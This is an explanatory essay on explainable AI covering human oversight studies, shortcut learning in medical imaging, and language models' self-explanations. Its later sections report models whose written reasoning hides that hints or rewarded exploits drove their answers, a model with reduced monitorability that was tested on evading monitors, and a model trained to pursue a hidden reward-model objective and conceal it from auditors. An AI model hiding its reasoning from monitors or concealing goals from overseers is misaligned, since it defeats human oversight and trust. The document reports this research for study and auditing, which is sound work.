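Averaged over many experiments, adding explanations to AI advice improves people's performance a little. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. People given AI advice and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. They did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people given the advice alone, in results covering 7,706 participants. In Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment, where the standard deviation was about 13 percentage points, a gain of 0.09 would have been roughly one percentage point of accuracy. The gain over advice alone was 0.28 standard deviations in the least carefully conducted studies and 0.05 in the most careful, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

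These averages combine experiments where explanations helped with some where they did harm. The most promising difference between them is whether participants found out if they had been right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. The review had found that people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone, though the combination did better where people outperformed the AI. Berger and colleagues found that the combination scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better partner when people had explanations but no feedback, and 0.30 above when they had both.

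This makes sense, because a reviewer who learns the outcome can discover which explanations accompany bad advice. But the estimate of 0.30 is based on only 24 results, and its uncertainty range includes zero. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The typical experiment was also a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, which is very different from a year of work in a lending department.

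Real reviewers often don't get the feedback they most need. The recruiter will find out whether the dispatcher he hires is any good, but not how the woman he rejected would have done. Similarly, a lender sees defaults on the loans it makes but doesn't learn which of the people it refused would have repaid. The professionals in Italy and Germany complained that they did not get feedback on their own decisions or the AI's. An employer could interview a random sample of low-scoring applicants to find out whether it was missing good ones, much as DUO's random checks provided a comparison with its risk profile. However, it would have to pay for interviews that its software was meant to avoid.

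The form of the explanation may also matter. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants were more accurate when they saw similar past cases than when they saw how much weight the AI gave each feature. A reviewer who sees that the AI got a similar case wrong may realize that its prediction is unreliable. Feature weights helped mainly when a participant disagreed with them. However, Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation across studies, so a regulator would have weak grounds for requiring past cases everywhere.

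People also respond differently to the same explanation. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was wrong and had low confidence in its answer, local explanations reduced overreliance among participants who do not much enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it among those who do. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking more easily convince themselves that a wrong answer is right once they have been given reasons for it.

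*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports one of the clearer gains. When people saw explanations in ordinary language, the share of cases in which they rightly followed or overruled the AI rose by 2.1 percentage points if the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points if it gave separate advice for each type of input. Unlike the reviewer in the worked example, participants did not catch measurably fewer errors, but the experiment provides no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

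Daish and colleagues report the largest improvement in fairness, but it is probably not real. They measured the gap between each participant's accuracy for black and white parole candidates, ignoring its direction. The average gap was 27 points when participants decided alone, 17 with AI advice and 11 with advice plus the bias chart. But participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and chance produces bigger gaps in smaller samples. Someone who treats both groups identically and is right 60 per cent of the time would on average show a gap of about 27 points over eight decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged the unequal numbers harmless, but on these figures, chance could account for the whole improvement.

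They also report that participants' refusals of parole were right in 63 per cent of cases with the chart, against 45 per cent without any AI. That comparison has a similar weakness. Overall accuracy was about 60 per cent throughout and half of the candidates had reoffended, so more than half of the refusals, taken together, must have been right even without the AI. The 45 per cent figure therefore probably comes from averaging over participants, some of whom refused parole only once or twice, or not at all. Participants agreed with the AI about as often with the chart as without it.

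### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies therefore make matters worse. An agency that might have hesitated to buy a faulty or controversial system can buy it and appoint a reviewer. The public gets a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved the decision.

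In the worked example, the reviewer accepts 18 of the AI's 20 errors when she has explanations. Without her, the agency would have to defend a system that is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Her review lowers that rate only to 19 per cent, but it lets the agency tell a court that a trained official considered every case.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it.

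Defenders of oversight reply that it sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece, mentions drivers who took over from autonomous cars in danger and British child welfare experts who corrected bad algorithmic advice. It also describes an experiment by its authors in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. The successes count against the view that oversight is useless everywhere, but they are consistent with Green's argument, since an agency whose reviewers catch errors could prove it.

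Others propose improving the reviewer's working conditions. FedScoop, in a commentary on American government, points out that a reviewer may satisfy the rules on paper while lacking the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge a system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists remedies:

- reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's;
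- they give a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing;
- managers keep the workload low enough for people to think, and check a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping;
- training includes cases in which the AI is known to be wrong;
- overruling the AI does not harm anyone's career, even where managers measure staff by how many cases they finish.

The rule about written reasons is easy to adopt and seems sensible, since many organisations ask for a reason only when a reviewer disagrees with the AI, which makes agreeing easier. Recording an independent judgement first is probably the strongest protection against simply following the AI, but a recruiter who has to assess 300 CVs before seeing any scores will see little point in having the software. None of the listed remedies deals directly with a reviewer who sees the bias and is content with it. To address that, an organisation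 would have to compare outcomes between groups after the human decisions as well as before them, and Gaudeul and colleagues recommend regular monitoring of this kind.

Better working conditions do not prove that reviewers catch errors. In a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) proposed that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or adds to it. The AI Act as passed does not require such tests. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. *READY or Not* (2026), a work on AI agents in companies, holds that the reviewer's success rate should be measured, or at least stated openly as an assumption.

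An organisation would need about 100 wrong outputs with explanations and 100 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that explanations had cut the share of errors reviewers catch from 25 to 10 per cent. If the AI is wrong in a fifth of cases, finding those 200 errors would take about 1,000 ordinary decisions, and somebody would have to know the right answer to each. Nobody knows the right answers in hiring, so the logistics firm could instead plant errors, such as a career gap that appears only because the software misread a date, and count how many its recruiters find. This would test whether recruiters notice mistakes in the data, but not whether they would question a penalty for a real career gap.

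## Explanations as a safety check on medical image models

Developers can check a medical model's predictions against what happened because hospitals learn which of their patients died, whereas employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have done. But a model can pass that check and still be dangerous. American researchers found this in the mid-1990s, when they trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients.

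*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which the most accurate models were neural networks. A less accurate model, made of readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. In a 2017 AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalled that the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real, even though they considered asthma a serious risk factor. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other patients.

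Suppose that 5 in 100 asthmatics died after intensive care and that 20 in 100 would have died without it. A model that gives asthmatics a 5 per cent risk fits the hospital's records, including any the developers held back for testing, because those patients had intensive care too. If a hospital relied on the model to send asthmatics home, 20 in 100 would die. Testing on more of these records would not reveal the problem, and correcting the model would make it look less accurate.

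The researchers could have repaired the neural networks, for instance by retraining them without asthmatics, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else they had learned. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home as well. The team chose logistic regression, which gives each fact about a patient a single weight, so anyone could correct the weight for asthma by hand.

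That choice reduced accuracy somewhat. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one of the project's datasets, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to another of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a model from the same family as Amsterdam's Smart Check, which has a separate curve for each input. It scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843, and it learned the asthma pattern again. It also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the risk of death, probably for the same reason. The original project had also settled on a readable model, but nobody on it had noticed these two patterns. Even a readable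 model has to be read by someone who knows enough medicine to recognize that such patterns are surprising.

Whether the pattern is a fault also depends on what the model is for. In his slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the original model correct for insurers, who want to predict deaths under the care patients normally get. The model needs repair only if doctors will use it to decide on that care.

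### COVID-19 models that recognised the source of an X-ray

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) built similar models to find out what such models had learned. Their first dataset followed the usual approach, combining 408 X-rays of COVID patients, collected from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of other people from a single American hospital.

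With data like these, any consistent difference between the two sources predicts who has COVID. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), his computer science department at the University of Washington, that a system can then "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology". Researchers use the term *shortcut* for a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

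The second dataset was meant to be better because its 1,596 COVID X-rays and 96,270 others came from the same region of Spain, though from different hospitals and periods. The researchers trained models on each dataset, then tested each model on new images from its own dataset and on images from the other one.

DeGrave and colleagues report that the models had an AUC of about 0.99 on images from their own dataset. On the other dataset, one set of models scored 0.76 and the other 0.70. Guessing scores 0.5, so the first set lost about half of its advantage over guessing and the second lost about 60 per cent. Simpler models did no better. The gap remained when the researchers counted an X-ray from the Spanish COVID collection as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

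This fall in performance was enough to show that something was wrong. To find out what, the researchers turned to heat maps.

### How a heat map is made

A heat map is a feature attribution for an image. It colours each pixel by how much that pixel contributed to the model's score. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called Expected Gradients, which compares the patient's X-ray with reference images, in this case X-rays of people without COVID. For pixel i, the contribution is

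φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the pixel's brightness in the patient's X-ray and x′ᵢ is its brightness in a reference image. The last term, the slope, is how fast the model's score f rises as the pixel gets brighter. Because the slope in a neural network varies, the software measures it at many blends of the two images and averages the results over many reference images.

Suppose a model looks at only two pixels, one in the lung and one in the corner, where radiographers place a letter to mark the patient's left or right side. Its score is 2 × lung brightness + 8 × letter brightness. The lung pixel has brightness 0.6 in the patient's X-ray and 0.4 in the reference image, so it contributes (0.6 − 0.4) × 2 = 0.4 to the difference between the two scores. The letter pixel has brightness 1 in the X-ray and 0 in the reference image, so it contributes (1 − 0) × 8 = 8. The two contributions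 add up to the whole difference, 8.4, and on the heat map the letter is 20 times as strong as the lung.

The real maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters, whose style differed between the sources, and arrows added to X-rays for publication. In one COVID patient's image, the map most strongly highlighted the bottom corners, outside the lungs. In another, it highlighted only the diaphragm. Radiologists do not routinely look for COVID in either place.

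The researchers also trained a second kind of network to redraw X-rays of people without COVID to look like those of COVID patients, and the reverse. The redrawn X-rays are counterfactual explanations. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but it also added or removed letters and altered the edges of the image.

### Checking the explanation by changing the image

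A highlighted letter is only a clue, so DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the letters really mattered. They swapped the letters between an X-ray of a COVID patient and one of a person without COVID, and ran both through the model again. In a third X-ray they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to be in the COVID images. Converted from log odds to probabilities, their examples give these results:

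| Change to the X-ray | Estimated chance of COVID before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No COVID, with the COVID patient's letter | 1 in a million | 50% |
| COVID, with the other person's letter | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| No COVID, with shoulders moved up | 1 in 76,000 | 1 in 120 |

As a control, the researchers made 1,000 similar changes with randomly chosen patches of the same size. In each of the three tests, at most four of the random patches had a larger effect than the letter or shoulders. The letter alone moved the model from near-certainty that a person was healthy to roughly even odds, although removing the letter from the COVID patient's image hardly changed the diagnosis.

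These checks also showed that testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. The difference in patient positioning existed in both datasets, so a model that relied on it would have kept some of its accuracy on the unfamiliar images. Even the 0.76 may therefore overstate how well the models detected disease.

The flawed models probably did little harm. One of them, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, possibly only for research. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors normally diagnosed COVID with a laboratory test.

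### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

A heat map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a model's learned values with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and made a new heat map at each step. A map that explains the model should change completely by the end, because none of what the model learned is left.

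Maps made directly from the slopes changed, and so did those from GradCAM, a popular method that uses the larger patterns in a network's last image-processing layer. Maps from two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same throughout. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any learning. A doctor who saw the outline of a lung on such a map might conclude that the model had analyzed the lung.

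In a second test, the researchers trained a model on randomly shuffled labels, so it could only memorise its training images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

Expected Gradients extends Integrated Gradients, whose maps still looked like the original object after much of the network had been randomized, even though the pattern of positive and negative contributions had collapsed. The swapped letters are therefore an important part of the COVID study, because the heat maps alone could have misled its readers.

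*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged the randomisation test by showing that its result depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, almost any method will highlight it. When the experimenters put two objects in each picture and trained the model to name only one, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. A failed test is therefore a reason to distrust a method for a given task, but not proof that it is useless everywhere. Passing is even weaker evidence, because a map can change with the model and still be wrong about it.

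Some later work avoids adding a separate explanation to a finished model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image model whose map comes from the same calculation as its answer, and the map changes greatly when the model's values are randomised. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) searches a chest X-ray model for the components that respond to annotations on the image. This is more ambitious than a heat map, but the paper's review of earlier research found no case of anyone locating such a mechanism in a medical model of this type.

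*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, published in October 2026, found that only 18.8 per cent of studies used any explanation method, and most of those used GradCAM. GradCAM passed the randomisation test, but Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a 2022 comparison in which heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on chest X-rays. When a map misses the diseased area, a doctor can't tell whether the map is wrong or the model relied on a different area.

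### Shortcuts in newer models

One of the best-known shortcuts involves a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax. Doctors treat it by inserting a drain, which is visible on an X-ray. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) point out that popular datasets include many images taken after treatment, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead. Such a model does worst on untreated patients, who need it most.

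An overall detection rate can hide this. If 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, and a model detects 95 per cent of those 80 but only half of the 20 without one, it finds 86 of the 100. A hospital that saw only the overall rate would not know that the model misses half of the untreated patients.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier model with an AUC of 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on those without. They then examined MedCLIP, a medical model trained on images and text, by attaching 17 small classifiers at different depths of its image network to see where confidence in a diagnosis emerged. Confidence diverged late in the network, as it had in earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts in one part of an image. Among patients whose lungs had not collapsed, confidence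 was higher when a drain was present.

The evidence that MedCLIP relies on drains is weaker than it is for the older model. MedCLIP's AUC was only slightly higher with drains (0.840) than without (0.812). The labels were also unreliable. Of five images the researchers checked by eye, three had a drain that the automatic labelling missed. Another collection contained an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases. An auditor can't measure reliance on drains properly without knowing which patients have them.

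People can also easily mistake information that a model contains for information that it uses. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes this distinction and reports an experiment on UNI, a model for tissue images. A classifier could identify which hospital an image came from using UNI's internal data, with an AUC of 0.948. A correction reduced this to 0.579, while the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so disease detection needed little of the hospital information. Removing such information can still do harm in other cases, because a hospital that takes sicker patients does have more disease.

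*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites work in which networks exploited shortcut cues in medical images that humans do not notice. A heat map might mark the right area without showing a radiologist what the model had found there.

The most extreme shortcut is to ignore the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked the leading general-purpose models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, about pictures they had not supplied. On average, the models confidently described the missing pictures more than 60 per cent of the time. The medical images that Gemini 3 Pro made up often showed urgent conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma.

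When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six standard tests, four such models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average. They also trained a small text-only model, which beat the leading models on a large set of questions about chest X-rays and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It had picked up patterns in the wording of the questions. Its written explanations of what the X-rays showed were comparable to those of models that were given the images.

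Removing the images exposed this model, which neither the accuracy figures nor the explanations would have done. Any hospital could do the same before buying a similar product. Developers have since replaced these models, which are a year old, but the tests have the same weakness when used on newer ones.

### Whether validation makes explanations unnecessary

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argue that thoroughly testing a model's performance, known as validation, protects patients better than explaining individual results. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarize this position and respond to it in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. In Ghassemi's view, explanations can help developers study a model as a whole, but a doctor with one patient usually can't tell whether an explanation is sensible and has to rely on intuition. If a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor sees a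 kidney, but the model may have reacted to something else in the same place.

Other critics add that medicine already relies on drugs whose mechanism nobody understands, because trials have shown that they work. *To explain or not to explain?* reviews similar arguments and warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, call the result "ersatz understanding". The experiments on how reviewers rely on explanations give these critics some support.

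Cinà and colleagues largely accept the point about images, but reply that an explanation based on health records is easier to judge, because a doctor knows what a glucose level means and can see whether it should matter for this patient. More importantly, they argue that developers do not have to choose between validation and explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from ordinary patients. Developers can use explanations to discard an implausible model before a trial, or to decide which characteristics to balance between the trial groups.

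The pneumonia case strongly supports this reply. Testing on past records could not have revealed the problem with asthma. A randomised trial could have, but only by sending some asthmatics home and recording whether they died. Reading the rule revealed the problem without putting anyone at risk.

The COVID case supports both sides. Testing on another dataset revealed the failure without any explanation of the model, as Ghassemi and colleagues would expect. But that test could not identify the cause, and it missed shortcuts that worked on both datasets. The heat maps suggested what to test next, and the decisive evidence came from changing the letters and measuring the effect, which is a form of validation.

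Explanations therefore seem most useful to the people who design the tests. A developer who sees a heat map highlight a drain can report results separately for patients without one. There is much less evidence that heat maps help a radiologist decide whether to trust a particular diagnosis, and a poor map could easily reassure her that a wrong diagnosis is right.

### What device regulators ask for

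The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, puts most weight on evidence about performance. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what manufacturers should submit before selling a device that uses AI, covering the data, the model's development, risk assessment, validation, labelling and monitoring after sale. It also recommends that manufacturers collect evidence on whether the device benefits people similarly across race, ethnicity, sex and age. The appendices cover transparency and include an example of a *model card*, a short summary of a model for its users.

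Results by race and sex would not by themselves have exposed the letters or the drains. A manufacturer would also have had to think of comparing patients with and without a drain, or images from different hospitals.

The document is a non-binding draft, marked "not for implementation". Even if it is finalised, manufacturers could still use another approach that satisfies the law. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency plans to finalise it over the coming year.

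The FDA has already finalized its guidance on updates. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer describe future changes to a model when it first applies. The manufacturer then needs no new application for each change the plan covers, as Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). This could make it quicker to retrain a model on better images, but a manufacturer would struggle to plan a fix for a shortcut it has not found.

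In the European Union, the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to AI in medical devices from August 2028.

The FDA has so far only asked for views on devices based on generative AI, which can write a report on an X-ray. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to assess the risks of these devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's idea of ranking devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. For example, if an upload failed and a device described an X-ray it had never received, a radiologist looking at the real image would probably notice, but a device that could order treatment by itself might act on the description.

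## Language models that explain themselves

A heat map comes from a separate calculation on a finished model, but a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write an explanation itself. If the logistics firm used one to score applications, its recruiter could ask why the woman got 62, and the model might answer that she lacks recent experience as a dispatcher. This answer takes almost no effort to get, and anyone can read it. But the model produces it the same way it produces all its text, by calculating which words are likely to come next, so it may give a plausible reason for a low score that isn't what lowered hers.

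A model that explains a decision can usually argue for the opposite one too. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) told five models about decisions on job applicants, patients, borrowers and defendants, and asked them to explain each decision and then to justify the opposite decision about the same person. The models returned a text every time, except for four requests that failed for technical reasons. A lender that copied such a text into a refusal letter could easily break the American rule that the reasons it gives must be accurate.

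### Stated reasons, written reasoning and internal measurements

The model answers the recruiter's question with a *stated reason*. This is the weakest evidence of what caused the score, because the model has already given the score and only has to write something that fits it.

Many newer models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. This *written reasoning*, or chain of thought, is better evidence because the model processes its own earlier text as it continues, so a step can affect the result. Researchers can test whether it does by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably mattered little. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models and found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied a great deal from task to task.

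*Internal measurements* are taken from a model's calculations rather than from what it writes about itself. For every word it processes, a language model produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that occur with a particular topic, such as being graded. Someone still has to interpret the patterns, and usually only the developer has access to the activations.

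An auditor who can only send text to a model can ignore its stated reasons and change the input instead. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, removed one word at a time and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer fell:

importance of a word = confidence with the word − confidence without it

This is the subtraction that the court in Bayreuth ordered for credit scores, and it can miss combined effects in the same way.

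Zhang and colleagues, of the business software company Workday, then made small edits to the texts, such as adding typing errors, and checked whether the most important word stayed the same. It changed in 47 per cent of cases for two older, smaller models and in 8 per cent for the largest language model they tried. The texts were film reviews and news items, so the results may not carry over to job applications. The test also doesn't show whether an explanation is correct, because an explanation can stay the same after every edit and still be wrong.

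### Testing written reasoning with a hint

To find out whether a model's reasoning leaves something out, an experimenter needs to know what influenced the answer, and usually does this by adding an influence to the prompt. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question. The experimenter asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, and the model now answers C. The reasoning is faithful on this point if it mentions the professor's opinion as a reason for choosing C, and unfaithful if it gives only a chemical argument.

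faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers that changed to match the hint

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran this test on two models. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Models rewarded in training for exploiting such hints used them more often, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

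Young repeated the test in 2026 with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of several hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Young measured faithfulness in two ways. The stricter method used another language model to judge whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint. The looser method searched the reasoning for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models.

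| Hint | Answers that changed to match | Acknowledged, stricter grader | Acknowledged, looser grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's data | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

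The stricter grader found an acknowledgement in 69.7 per cent of cases overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably do better.

These results do not show that models have become more honest since 2025. DeepSeek-R1's rate went from 39 to 74.8 per cent between the two studies, but Young's hints were more explicit, the graders differed, and the company serving the model may have updated it. The professor's row shows how much the grader matters. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half of the cases it did not show that the answer depended on the professor's view.

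Some answers would have changed without any hint. When Young only reordered the options so that the wrong answer came first, 186 of 5,976 answers changed to that option. If 186 of the 650 answers in the first row also changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in about half of the remaining 464 cases, rather than in 35.5 per cent of all 650.

Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for tell-tale words, which appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning and 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the information, but the answer to a multiple-choice question may be a single letter, which leaves no room to mention a professor. Either way, someone who sees only the answer learns much less than someone who can read the reasoning.

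A bias auditor should be cautious about even the best of these rates, because a woman's name at the top of a CV is much less conspicuous than an announcement that somebody broke into the answer key. Veldanda cites an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which models gave stereotyped answers and often justified them in their reasoning without mentioning the stereotype.

### A newer model with less readable reasoning

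Written reasoning can leave things out and still be useful for catching bad behaviour, so researchers also measure *monitorability*, roughly how well a reader can detect a problem from the reasoning. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

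Part of the reason may be the model's design. The trade news site Forkast reports that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which makes its internal traces less legible. Such designs generally run part of the network repeatedly before producing the next word, so more of the calculation leaves no text. Forkast also reports that the controllability of the written reasoning rose from 16.1 per cent in the preceding model to 60.9 per cent. A model that can shape its reasoning on instruction can presumably also leave things out when told to.

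OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* notes that most of this evidence comes from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. It adds that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions, and that OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the system card, considers some of these reassurances unjustified, including those about hidden reasoning. The objection about hidden reasoning is reasonable, because failing to find hidden messages is weak evidence that there are none when the method of hiding them is unknown.

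### Whether everyone gets an equally good explanation

People may act on a model's explanation whether or not it is true, so an applicant who gets a curt explanation is worse off than one who gets useful detail. Veldanda looked for such differences in explanations using 80 scenarios, 20 each in hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each scenario had two versions with the same facts and decision but a different name or other sign of the person's sex, race, age or religion. Testing five models produced 400 pairs of explanations.

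The two explanations in a pair differed in length by 30 words on average. The gap was 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 13 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Veldanda found statistically significant disparities in length and in all seven other features compared, including tone, hedging and reading level.

That finding is weaker than it sounds. Veldanda, like Daish and colleagues in their parole experiment, ignored the direction of each difference. A model that wrote more for the man in half the pairs and more for the woman in the other half would still show a disparity. The study also did not compare two men's names, which would probably produce slightly different texts too.

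The figures that show the direction of the differences are more useful. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men. Explanations for people with Muslim names were 14 words shorter than those for people with Christian names and gave about 1.5 fewer separate reasons, though this comes from only eight scenarios. None of the five features Veldanda compared in this way differed significantly by race. Across all groups, four of 25 comparisons passed the usual threshold for significance, and about one would be expected to pass by chance alone.

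Veldanda then told the two models with the largest disparities either to ignore personal characteristics or to explain every decision in equal detail. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length or tone. Veldanda suspects that the disparities come from training, but such instructions wouldn't remove random variation either. Comparing pairs of names from the same group would help to show whether the disparities are random.

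### The search for a planted objective

Safety auditors don't know in advance what to look for. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could still find an objective that its researchers had deliberately trained into a version of Claude, as described in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*.

The objective was to get high scores from *reward models*, programs that rate a language model's answers during training, even where users would want something else. The researchers first trained Claude on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models. One was giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it was unsuitable. A more dangerous one was giving answers lower scores for advising users to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. They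 left the other five out of this training to check that the model had learned the general objective and not only the 47 behaviors.

Four teams investigated without knowing any of this. Three had the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

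Direct questions were little use because the researchers had trained the model to deflect them. One trick was to make it write the user's next message, since they had trained it to conceal things only in its own replies. Samuel Marks, one of the lead researchers, told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "totally spill the beans". Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that this happened in 1.2 per cent of attempts in the original experiment, compared with 11.4 per cent when auditors had the model complete a third-person text about the assistant. In their own copy of the experiment, which used a different model with further training in concealment, both tricks almost entirely stopped working.

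Teams with access to the weights could also use a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a model's activations into thousands of patterns, which researchers label by looking at the texts that trigger them. Some patterns were active when the model was pursuing its objective, even in response to innocent questions. Later work qualified this apparent success for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that AI auditors could solve the exercise with a sparse autoencoder built using the invented documents, but not with one built without them. The tool may therefore have worked partly as a complicated way of searching the training data.

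Four teams are too few to separate the value of access from the skill of the people, and nobody can play twice once they know the answer. Researchers therefore repeated the exercise with AI auditors, which can start afresh any number of times:

| Auditor | What it could use | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams | Weights and training data | 3 of 3 |
| One human team | Messages only | 0 of 1 |
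| AI auditor, 2025 | Messages, internal tools and training data | 13% of attempts |
| Many such auditors pooling their findings | The same | 42% |
| AI auditor, 2026 | Messages and internal tools, no training data | Under 3% |
| The same, with activations translated into words | No training data | 12–15% |

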